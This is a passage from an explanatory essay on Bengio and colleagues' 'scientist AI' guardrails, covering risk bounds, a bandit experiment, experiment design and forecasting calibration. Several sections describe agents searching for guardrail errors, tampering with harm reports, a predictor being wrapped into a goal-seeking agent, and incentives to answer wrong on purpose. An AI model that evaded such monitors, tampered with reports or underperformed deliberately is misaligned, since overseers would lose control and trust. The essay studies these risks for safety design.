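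In the earlier example, the two plausible theories about the compound have posteriors of 0.86 and 0.14. The risk to the next animal is 0.001 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second. The weighted average is about 0.029, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 approves the dose. But if the second theory is right, the dose is four times as risky as the threshold allows.

A more cautious guardrail uses the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. Here that is 0.2, so the guardrail blocks the dose. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, whereas acting on the highest forecast never underestimates the risk.

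The average is still the right number for someone who only wants to keep the expected number of sick animals low. The cautious estimate is useful when the goal is assurance that the true risk is below a limit. It also needs a rule for which theories to include, because almost any action ends in disaster under some far-fetched theory.

### Guarantees for independent and dependent data

The 2024 paper has one rule for independent observations and another for dependent ones. Both assume that the true theory, T*, is among the theories considered and has a prior above zero. Let D be the data, x the situation and proposed action, and H the harm.

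For independent observations, the guardrail picks the theory T′ with the highest product of plausibility and risk, P(T | D) × P(H | x, T, D). Bengio and colleagues proved that after some number of observations

P(H | x, T*, D) ≤ P(H | x, T′, D)

so the chosen theory's risk is at least as high as the true one. In the example, the products are 0.00086 and 0.028, so the guardrail uses the second theory's risk of 0.2. The proof relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior. Any other theory with a larger product must then owe it to a higher predicted risk.

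The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. Suppose the compound makes 95 percent of animals ill, but the first five stayed healthy by chance. The posterior probability of the true theory is then about one in seven million, and the rule still returns 0.2.

An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior is at least 1 − δ, however long the data collection continues. If the true theory started at 0.25, the chance that it ever falls below 0.025 is at most 10 percent. This bound holds because one divided by the posterior doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price: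 if holding a share brings no expected profit, the chance that its price ever grows tenfold is at most 10 percent.

This leads to a simple bound on the true risk:

P(H | x, T*, D) ≤ max P(T | D) × P(H | x, T, D) / (δ × P(T*))

where the maximum is over all theories. In the example it gives 0.028 / 0.025, or about 1.1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

A second bound is tighter. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.02, it keeps the two plausible theories about the compound and drops the third, under which nearly every animal falls ill. If α is smaller than δ × P(T*), then with probability at least 1 − δ

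P(H | x, T*, D) ≤ max P(H | x, T, D)

where the maximum is now only over the theories that the guardrail kept. This holds at every step and for every action. If the true theory had a prior of 0.25, α = 0.02 gives a guarantee of 92 percent. That figure is the share of possible data histories in which the guardrail never underestimates the risk, and it doesn't apply to one particular history.

α is hard to set because nobody knows the prior of the true theory. If each additional bit halves the prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still. The guardrail would then keep an enormous number of theories, and nearly every action would look disastrous under at least one of them. One might be that the compound turns deadly at New Year, which was only 1,024 times less probable than the simple theory that it is harmless. Bengio and colleagues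 list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. The guardrail must also find the most alarming plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action, which is a hard search.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Each of the 10 arms had 10 visible features that were either present or absent. An arm's average reward was how many of the features on a hidden list it had, and each reward also included random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists served as a theory with the same prior.

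The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeded a limit. The researchers set the limit at the best arm's expected average reward, so pulling an arm with that average would cause an explosion half the time. The arms with the highest average rewards were therefore the most dangerous, as can happen when profit conflicts with safety. The agent chose an arm up to 25 times, partly at random but favouring arms it expected to give high rewards. The episode also ended if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

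The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 10 percent | Generally higher than with the average |
| Uses the average over theories | None at low thresholds, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Rule for independent data | Few | Low |
| Rule for dependent data, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low, because it rejected almost every action |
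| Rule for dependent data, α near 1 | Many, because it rejected few actions | Higher up to a point, then reduced by early explosions |

With intermediate values of α, the cautious rule performed much like the average, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore shows that a designer can increase safety by lowering α, though the loss of reward becomes very large near zero. It doesn't show that the cautious rule is better in practice. Each theory in this experiment has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee of 90 percent requires α to be below about 0.0001.

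A separate test, with no guardrail and no explosions, compared the cautious estimates with the true risks. For larger values of α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But at those values, they were usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50 percent. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would do less damage.

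In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls these toy settings in which the calculations can be exact. A computer can check all 1,024 theories. But a guardrail for a real agent would have to rely on a neural network's approximation, and the theorems don't cover errors in that approximation.

### Comparing an answer with silence

The 2026 guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. For an answer q and a context c, which can include earlier questions, Bengio and colleagues define the increase in risk as

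logit Q(H | c, do(answer = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(answer = noprediction))

where Q is the predictor's estimate and logit stands for the log-odds. They count a negative result as zero. If the increase reaches the threshold for a single answer, the scaffold withholds the answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps would work and a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the imagined system withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without the answer were 10 percent, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by 1.35.

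When a harm is rare, log-odds measure relative changes in its probability. A tenfold rise from one in a million counts as 2.3, while raising the risk of a common harm from 50 to 52 percent counts as 0.08, even though the second change adds more than 2,000 times as much probability. The rule is therefore strict about making rare disasters more likely and lenient about harms that are already common. That suits catastrophes, but a hospital would probably also want to limit the absolute increase.

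The 2026 rule averages risk over theories, but because it compares that risk with the risk of inaction, it can catch cases that a fixed threshold misses. Suppose an animal has a 0.1 percent chance of falling ill without the compound. The averaged risk of 2.9 percent with the compound is an increase of 3.4, so a threshold of 1 would block the dose. But suppose a theory with a posterior of 0.1 percent predicts that an answer will certainly cause a disaster, while every other theory puts the risk at 1 percent with or without the answer. The average rises only to 1.1 percent, an increase of about 0.1, so the rule allows the answer. The cautious rule of 2024 would block it if α were small enough.

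Bengio and colleagues reply that plausible dangerous interpretations already raise the average, and that designers can set a conservative threshold. This is reasonable, but it lacks the 2024 paper's guarantee about the true risk. The newer predictor also keeps its theories implicit, so designers can't pick the most alarming one from a list. A scaffold could recover some caution by querying the predictor for the risk under specific worrying hypotheses the Explainer proposes.

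### Small risks that add up

In the bandit experiment, even the guardrail that knew the true risks allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each of 25 choices has a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93 percent. A deployed system might answer millions of questions, so even a small risk per answer could add up to a large one.

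A whole deployment can therefore exceed A_safe even when each answer stays below its own threshold. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the answers, either in fixed shares or through a running budget, and leave the details to future work.

Fixed shares of A_safe quickly become too small to use. If A_safe is 1 and the system will release a million answers whose effects add up, each answer may raise the log-odds by only 0.000001. An error of 0.01 in the predictor's estimate would be 10,000 times that limit. With a running budget, the system can use almost none of the budget on rain forecasts and more on medical questions. Once the budget runs out, the system must refuse every answer with a measurable risk, or someone must decide to reset the budget.

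Two answers may also be harmless separately but dangerous together. Including earlier questions in the context helps, because the predictor can then estimate the harm of the latest answer given what the system has already released.

The reverse case is harder because the formula changes only one answer and leaves the rule for all the others unchanged. Suppose either of two answers would cause the harm on its own, and the predictor expects the system to release both. Withholding only one would then make no difference, so each counts as adding no risk, and the guardrail can approve both. Detecting this requires comparing the whole deployment with complete silence. The paper uses that comparison to define A_safe, but the guardrail doesn't use it to check an answer.

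### Who decides what counts as harm

Bengio and colleagues let people choose the harm H, because the choice depends on values. In one of their examples, H is the system causing a single actor to gain more than a certain amount of economic, computational or political resources. Somebody has to set that amount and decide whether an elected government counts as a single actor. The guardrail won't block an answer that causes only harms that H doesn't cover.

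Designers can describe the harm in ordinary language, and the predictor can consider several readings of the description. Suppose a hospital forbids "severe harm to patients", and the predictor gives a 20 percent probability to the reading that intense but temporary pain counts. A treatment that is certain to cause such pain and nothing worse then has a 20 percent risk of severe harm, averaged over the readings. A guardrail that used the plausible reading with the highest risk would put the figure at 100 percent and block a treatment that most patients might accept.

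The 2026 paper concedes that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that H doesn't need to be perfect, because training never pushes the predictor to satisfy it. This is a good argument for the predictor, but an agent behind the guardrail may be under that pressure, since it can succeed only with actions that the definition fails to cover.

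The data about harm can be misleading too. If the system learns about harm from incident reports, "harm occurred" and "someone reported harm" fit the data equally well while the reporting works. Once an agent prevents a report, the data favour the second meaning, under which unreported harm doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the cautious guardrail will very probably keep both meanings on its list until the first such failure. If the correct meaning treats tampering with the reports as harmful in itself, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

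### When refusing is harmful

The comparison with silence works only if silence is the safe choice, which is plausible for most questions to a forecasting system. But if a self-driving car is heading for an obstacle and the guardrail blocks every manoeuvre, the car crashes. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis and say that an agent needs a conservative default action.

Suppose braking is the default and has a 4 percent risk of injury, while swerving has a 2 percent risk. A fixed threshold of 1 percent would block both. The 2026 comparison, with braking instead of silence as the default, would permit swerving because it adds no risk compared with braking. However, the comparison permits more dangerous actions when the default is more dangerous. If the brakes had failed and braking carried a 60 percent risk, the comparison would permit swerving even at a 50 percent risk.

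The guardrail also does not count the good that an answer might do, unless withholding it would make H more likely. If H covers only poisonings, refusing to answer a question about a life-saving drug carries no penalty under the rule. The bandit experiment measured the lost reward, and a company would need a similar measure to notice that its guardrail was blocking useful work.

### Harms without precedent

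For harms with few or no precedents, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and its calibration is hard to test. In their 2026 definition of total risk, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε to avoid infinite log-odds. If ε were one in a million, an increase from one in a billion to one in ten million would count as no change, although the risk had grown a hundredfold. A smaller ε preserves such differences, but only an extremely accurate predictor could estimate them.

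### Agents that look for mistakes

A capable agent may propose the actions that the guardrail misjudges, either because it searches for them or because its training rewarded getting past the guardrail. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 different dangerous actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved.

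The 2026 safety theorem doesn't help much here, because an agent can search for errors in the risk estimate that are useful to it instead of relying on chance. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial questions outside the theorem's scope, and in 2024 they had already listed agents learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate as an open problem.

Operators can limit the number of proposals, stop an agent after repeated refusals and avoid training it on the guardrail's decisions. The 2026 paper suggests a separate estimator of the predictor's error, so that the guardrail can be stricter where mistakes are likely. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio also wants the guardrail to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. This would help the guardrail understand the agent's plans, but even a more intelligent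 predictor can make errors that an agent could find.

### From theory to a working guardrail

In LawZero's July 2026 press release, its research director Iulian Serban called the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The same month, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail tool for existing models, and that it hadn't yet settled on an eventual product.

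LawZero does not appear to have published a guardrail prototype or benchmark in 2026. In its research overview, LawZero describes guardrails as something it expects the Scientist AI to provide. The bandit experiment is therefore still the main published test of the guardrail idea, and it used neither a trained predictor nor the 2026 log-odds rule.

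## Designing experiments, making discoveries and the risk of misuse

A system that only predicts could still speed up research by helping scientists choose their next experiment. In a cycle that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, the system starts with several theories that fit the data, and a generator proposes experiments that would distinguish between them. People run or simulate those experiments, and the results are added to the data for the next round. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific discovery therefore doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

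### Ranking experiments by what they would reveal

The expected information gain of an experiment is how much it should reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. For an experiment e and data D, it is

IG(e) = Σ P(T | D) × P(y | T, e) × log₂ [P(y | T, e) / P(y | e, D)]

where the sum runs over all theories T and all possible outcomes y. The term P(y | e, D) is the probability of the outcome averaged over the theories. The result is in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely theories.

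Suppose animals on a farm fall ill, and the cause is either the feed or the water, with equal probability. A vet can give the herd clean water for a week and see whether the illness stops, or test the animals' blood for inflammation.

| Result | Probability if the feed is the cause | Probability if the water is the cause | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness stops on clean water | 20% | 90% | 55% | 0.40 bits |
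| Blood test shows inflammation | 50% | 60% | 55% | 0.007 bits |

The results of the two tests are equally hard to predict, but the first test is more than 50 times as informative. If the illness stops, the probability that the water is the cause rises to 82 percent. If it continues, the probability that the feed is the cause rises to 89 percent. The blood test would leave the probability of the more likely cause at 55 or 56 percent, because both theories predict almost the same result.

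When there are only two possible tests, a short program can do the whole calculation. There are far too many possible molecules or laboratory procedures to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a GFlowNet to generate experiments, producing more informative ones more often. To reduce the computation, they would first train another network to estimate the information gain. Each training example starts with a candidate experiment, a theory drawn from the posterior and an outcome drawn from that theory's predictions. The target is the logarithm in the formula. If the sampled theory is that the water causes the illness, and the illness stops, the target is log₂(0.9 / 0.55), or 0.71. If the illness continues, it is −2.17. Over many samples of theories and outcomes, the targets average 0.40, which is the information gain.

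The formula leaves out an experiment's cost and the harm it might do. Poisoning people could be very informative, so Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail check each experiment first. The formula also compares only the theories that the system has generated. For example, if a virus were making the animals ill, they would probably stay ill on clean water, and the vet would wrongly become more confident that the feed was the cause.

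### GFlowNets in drug discovery

In *Why Pool When You Can Flow?*, Zhang, Pandey and Cherkasov (2025) tested a very similar idea. They wanted to improve a classifier that predicts which molecules bind strongly to JAK2, a protein involved in some blood cancers. The usual method calculates the information gain for every molecule in a library and picks the highest-scoring ones for labelling. They instead trained a GFlowNet to build informative molecules atom by atom, with a reward that multiplied the information gain by several measures of how suitable the molecule would be as a drug.

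The classifier reached a peak F1 score of 0.30 with the GFlowNet and 0.32 with the usual method. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted binders that are real with the share of real binders that the classifier finds. The GFlowNet needed about 1.74 million evaluations to reach its peak, compared with 12.2 million for the usual method. The saving in time was smaller, at 12.5 percent for a library of 12 million molecules. Zhang and colleagues estimated that their method would be 2.5 times as fast as the usual one for a library of 50 million, because the computation it needs doesn't grow with the size of the library.

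This is good evidence that a GFlowNet can make the search for informative data more efficient. However, the labels came from docking, a computer calculation of how well a molecule fits a protein, rather than from laboratory tests. The classifier also still performed poorly with either method.

Much of the other published work is further removed from the laboratory. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced a widely used test in which a GFlowNet assembles up to eight building blocks into a molecule that should bind to sEH, a protein involved in heart and respiratory disease. The reward comes from a network trained on docking results for 300,000 random molecules, so each score is a prediction of what a docking calculation would give. *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026)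 still used a predictive model to score molecules on the sEH task. *Exploring Synthesizable Chemical Space with Iterative Pathway Refinements* (2025) reports that its method, which is not a GFlowNet, beat two GFlowNets on predicted binding to sEH.

A molecule that scores well is useless if nobody can make it. Koziarski, Rekesh and colleagues proposed Reaction-GFlowNet in 2024 because generated molecules were hard to make and therefore hard to test in practice.

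Molecules designed by a model can be very hard to make. In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for antibiotics against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. They compared a GFlowNet with their own reinforcement learning system, which combines purchasable ingredients through well-tested reactions. The GFlowNet generated 10,304 molecules, of which 1,152 passed the filters for predicted activity, solubility, novelty and diversity. The two versions of SyntheMol-RL generated similar totals, of which 186 and 205 passed. But chemical suppliers offered to make few of the molecules from the GFlowNet and a third system, at prices up to 62 times those for SyntheMol-RL's molecules.

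The suppliers made 79 of SyntheMol-RL's molecules, and 13 strongly inhibited the bacteria. Seven of these were structurally new, and one also worked against infected wounds in mice. The comparison put the GFlowNet at a disadvantage because it had only a rough score for how easy a molecule is to make. The result shows that the system with the most predicted hits can be the least useful in practice, but not that GFlowNets are inferior, since they can also build molecules from known reactions.

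### Whether choosing experiments is already agency

A generator trained to propose informative experiments fits the definition of an agent, because its training favours experiments based on their expected results.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed putting this agency in the scaffold too. In the farm example, the scaffold's code would query the predictor for the probability of each result under each theory, calculate the two information gains, remove any test that is too dangerous and print a ranking. Anyone reading the code can see exactly why the water test comes first, and neither choice benefits the predictor.

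That works well for two tests, but a generator for molecules is itself a neural network. People can read the code that trained it and still not know why it proposed a particular molecule. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, describe the decisions of such networks as opaque. They altered the parts of molecules that seemed most important to a GFlowNet, but this changed a calculated measure of drug quality only slightly, and they had not yet compared this with the effect of random alterations. It is therefore safer to treat the generator, like the Explainer, as an untrusted source of proposals and keep it separate from the predictor. Consequence invariance would rule out training the predictor on the generator's reward.

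A system that values information might also tamper with the source of that information. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested excluding such experiments and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is reasoning about. Scoring experiments by expected information gain also helps, because a thermometer rigged to always show 20 degrees gives the same reading under every theory and so scores zero. A cruder score that rewarded any reduction in uncertainty could be dangerous. If the system were scored on reducing uncertainty about next week's illnesses, it could get the highest score by slaughtering the herd, since no animals would be left to fall ill.

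Critics can accept all of this and still object that the loop as a whole acts. If a robotic laboratory automatically runs the top-ranked experiment and feeds the result into the next round, the whole system counts as an agent under the three-pillar account. The laboratory gives it affordances, the ranking gives it a preference for information, and the predictor gives it intelligence.

The objection is right about the system, and the 2026 paper doesn't claim otherwise. Readable code gives people a chance to intervene, but how much that helps depends on whether someone who understands the experiments reviews them before they run. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that people check a system's answers less carefully the more they trust it.

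### Whether agents will be better scientists

Gwern Branwen's essay is also the classic statement of the capability objection to designs like this one. Branwen argues that agents will be better than passive systems at learning and reasoning as well as acting, because the skills for choosing actions are also useful for choosing what to compute. A network can choose which parts of a question to focus on, how long to think and which data to learn from. An agent can also choose which new data to collect.

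Choosing each experiment after seeing the earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a compound is harmless up to some dose, and the limit could be at any of 1,024 levels. Researchers who had to fix all their tests in advance would need to try 1,023 doses. If they could see each result before choosing the next dose, they could start in the middle, halve the range each time, and finish after ten tests. Real experiments are noisier, and the gains are usually smaller. The essay mentions adaptive designs that outperform simple ones by 50 percent or more, and medical trials that can stop after a fraction of the planned number of patients.

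Yet the rule for finding the dose, which is to pick the test with the highest information gain each time, fits in a few lines of code. The example supports the claim that choosing data matters, but it is no reason to have a network with its own goals make the choice.

The essay also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than passive systems. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can match any passive system, and it can do better whenever actions help. This shows that a good enough agent exists, but not that training will produce one. The essay assumes there is enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting. The proof also covers only capability, and an agent that could behave like a harmless predictor may not do so.

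The antibiotic experiment by Swanson and colleagues is a useful test of the objection because it included a passive alternative, which scored 21 million randomly chosen molecules in about seven days.

| Method | Candidates scored or generated | Predicted hits | Potent in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, larger network | 10,983 | 11.6% | 11 of 38 |
| Reinforcement learning, smaller network | 9,228 | 5.3% | 2 of 41 |
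| Older search method without a learned guide | 11,630 | 3.0% | 0 of 38 |
| Scoring random molecules | 21,000,000 | 0.006% | 2 of 37 |

The larger version of a network that learned where to search did far better than a network that scored whatever it received. The smaller version did no better in the laboratory than random scoring, so learning where to search does not guarantee success. Six of the 13 potent molecules resembled a class of compounds with known antibacterial activity.

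SyntheMol-RL, however, acted only inside a computer. Its reward came from fixed predictions of activity and solubility, and it never learned from laboratory results. People set the filters, ordered the compounds, ran the tests and searched the literature. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that learned search helps, but it gives little reason to think that a discovery system must pursue goals in the outside world. A scientist AI could use a similar search to generate proposals, although its designers would have to accept a separate component, outside the predictor, trained by reinforcement learning.

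The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were more flexible than a program that only answers questions, but they used that flexibility in a way their developer hadn't chosen. Research agents that can pick their own methods may be similarly flexible and bring the same problem.

The objection that human review slows research is harder to answer, because review matters more as experiments get faster. If an experiment takes six days and a person needs another day to approve the next one, removing the reviewer shortens each round by only about 14 percent. But if a robot does the experiment in an hour and approval takes another hour, removing the reviewer doubles the speed. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the same point about high-speed trading, where even a short human delay is a severe disadvantage.

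The predictor also has to learn from each result, and retraining it is slow. It is quicker to include the new results and the system's earlier answers in the context of the next question, but the 2025 paper describes this as the way to turn a scientist AI into an agent. So a scientist AI might lose little by keeping people in the loop in fields where experiments are slow and expensive, such as medicine. The objection is much stronger in programming and other fields where experiments take seconds.

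### Turning a predictor into an agent

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. A program lists possible actions, queries the predictor for the probability that each would achieve a goal, carries out the one with the highest probability, and includes the result in the next query. With three options at each of ten steps, it could compare all 59,049 sequences before acting. Each query is an ordinary request for a probability, so the predictor can answer every one honestly and still provide the intelligence for a dangerous agent.

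A user could write a program that pursues a goal by querying the predictor. The predictor's lack of memory doesn't prevent this, because the program keeps the records. Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving any reference to the AI out of the questions, or having the AI assume that its answers have no effect on the world. Both measures guard against a hidden goal in the predictor, but they don't restrain a user who writes the goal into the program.

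Users could also turn the system into an agent without intending to. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of a user who asks a system for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the user has, so the best plan may be to let the AI run the project. A predictor with no desire for power could rate this plan highly just by judging correctly that it was likely to work. The user would have to decide whether success was worth the risk.

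### Honest answers to malicious questions

An AI's honesty can make misuse worse. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from an unreliable chatbot may waste months on mistakes, but with an accurate predictor they could learn which steps would fail. Choosing experiments by information gain is also open to misuse, because the same calculation could find the best test for a cure or a weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, found that several developers had added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also found that criminals and attackers linked to governments were using AI in their operations. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, since the attack on Hugging Face affected a real company. Being unable to rule out a biological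 danger doesn't show how large it is, and making a weapon takes more than knowledge. But a scientist AI that worked as intended should be better at science than the models in the report, so its developers would have at least as much reason for caution.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that misalignment may contribute to misuse when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of a model despite its safety training. A chatbot that learned to please people may comply when given a persuasive story. A predictor without the goal of pleasing users should be harder to persuade, which would remove one cause of misuse. The paper's safety argument still does not cover deliberate misuse, and it remains an open question in the paper whether the guarantees hold when several predictors interact.

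### Screening questions and controlling access

The guardrail is the first defence, but its refusals can reveal information. Suppose a user describes 16 procedures, only one of which would produce something dangerous. If the guardrail returns numbers for the 15 harmless ones and "noprediction" for the other, the user learns which one works, gaining four bits of information, as much as a full answer would have given. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to refuse all 16, so whether it refuses a query must depend on what the pattern of refusals would reveal.

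Screening is also difficult because malicious users are rare. Suppose ten out of a million biology questions come from people who intend harm, and a screening program flags 99 percent of those questions but also 1 percent of the innocent ones. It would flag about 10,000 innocent questions and about ten malicious ones, so only about one flagged question in 1,000 would be a real threat. Blocking all the flagged questions would obstruct a lot of legitimate research, and investigating each one would take a large staff.

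Both problems would be easier to manage if developers knew who was asking. A developer could answer general questions for everyone and reserve detailed ones about pathogens or software weaknesses for people at approved institutions. Verified accounts would also make it harder to split a dangerous question into harmless parts and ask them under different names. An institution could keep records of all questions, prevent any one person from changing the guardrail's threshold, and require its biosafety committee to approve experiments. But these measures shift some of the risk to the approved institutions, whose staff can also have bad intentions or have their passwords stolen.

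Developers can also limit what a system knows. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed using a general scientist AI to train narrow ones that each cover one field. A system that knew only about battery materials would be useful to a battery company and of little help to someone who wanted to make a virus. The general system would still exist, but far fewer people would need access to it.

All of these controls depend on users reaching the predictor only through the developer's code. Anyone who stole the network's parameters, or downloaded them if the developer published them, could run the predictor without the guardrail and put it in a loop that pursued any goal they chose. Separating the predictor from the scaffold makes the design easier to audit, but it also makes the safeguards easy to remove.

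Bengio and colleagues accept that hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and that regulations and treaties can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. They conclude that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one, and they would use the scientist AI to investigate whether a safe one is possible. They consider an untrusted agent unsuitable for this research because it might propose code with a back door that nobody could detect.

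## Testing whether the probabilities can be trusted

The guardrail, the ranking of experiments and the screening of questions all depend on the predictor's probabilities, so its users need ways to check them. A single outcome provides little evidence. If the predictor gives a bridge a 20 percent chance of closing this year and the bridge closes, the estimate may still have been right. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that a forecast of 0.7 can be called calibrated only as part of a larger set of forecasts.

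### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days in some town. A forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster says 90 percent on 50 of the days, 45 of which turn out wet, and 10 percent on the other 150, of which 15 are wet. This forecaster is also calibrated, and its forecasts are more useful because they distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't.

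The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total, c_b is the average stated probability in the bin and a_b is the share of its events that happened. Both forecasters have an ECE of zero.

A scoring rule can distinguish the two forecasters. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecaster who always says 30 percent scores 0.21, and the other scores 0.09. Like the log loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

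The two rules treat confident errors very differently. Suppose a predictor estimates the risk that a dose will kill an animal, and the animal dies.

| Stated risk | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| One in a million | 0.999998 | 13.8 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes the last three errors, while the log loss keeps growing. A stated risk of zero would have an infinite log loss, so researchers often cap it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting agents, uses a probability floor of 0.001 in its log loss, which limits the penalty to about 6.9. Stated risks of one in a thousand and one in a million then get the same score.

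Average scores can also hide skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the common ones has an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves their score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The first forecaster would still be far more useful for a guardrail.

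### How well language models forecast

ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, its questions come from prediction markets and databases such as records of share prices. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth.

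Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Dominus (2026) recalculated ForecastBench's results on market questions, where forecasters receive the current market price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons.

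*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found a similar gap on 4,974 questions. The best language model working alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, compared with 0.0757 for an external forecast that the researchers had calibrated on earlier data. Combining the two gave 0.0732, so the model's forecasts contained some information that the external forecast lacked.

These results are good enough that accuracy on everyday questions can't be the main reason to build a scientist AI. Its advantage would have to be honesty, or fewer errors on unusual and dangerous questions, which the tournaments hardly measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, this year. The essay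 counts that forecast as a failure, though some experts think the errors may all reflect one surprise, since AI capabilities tend to rise together. Either way, historical frequencies seem a poor guide to a field changing this fast.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Many calibration studies measure how confident a model is that its own answer is correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on mathematics competition problems, and all had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding only correct answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its reasoning became more accurate.

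A reward for correctness gives a model no reason to admit doubt. If its answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.7 whether it claims to be 70 or 99 percent sure. RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, subtracts a Brier penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Claiming 70 percent now earns 0.49 on average, and claiming 99 percent earns 0.41.

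Using the log loss as the penalty would give a model an incentive to answer some problems wrong on purpose. On a problem that the model has a 30 percent chance of solving, a real attempt with an honest confidence of 30 percent would score −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would score 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt would average 0.09. A scientist AI's predictor doesn't have this incentive, because it assigns a probability to a statement that someone else has chosen.

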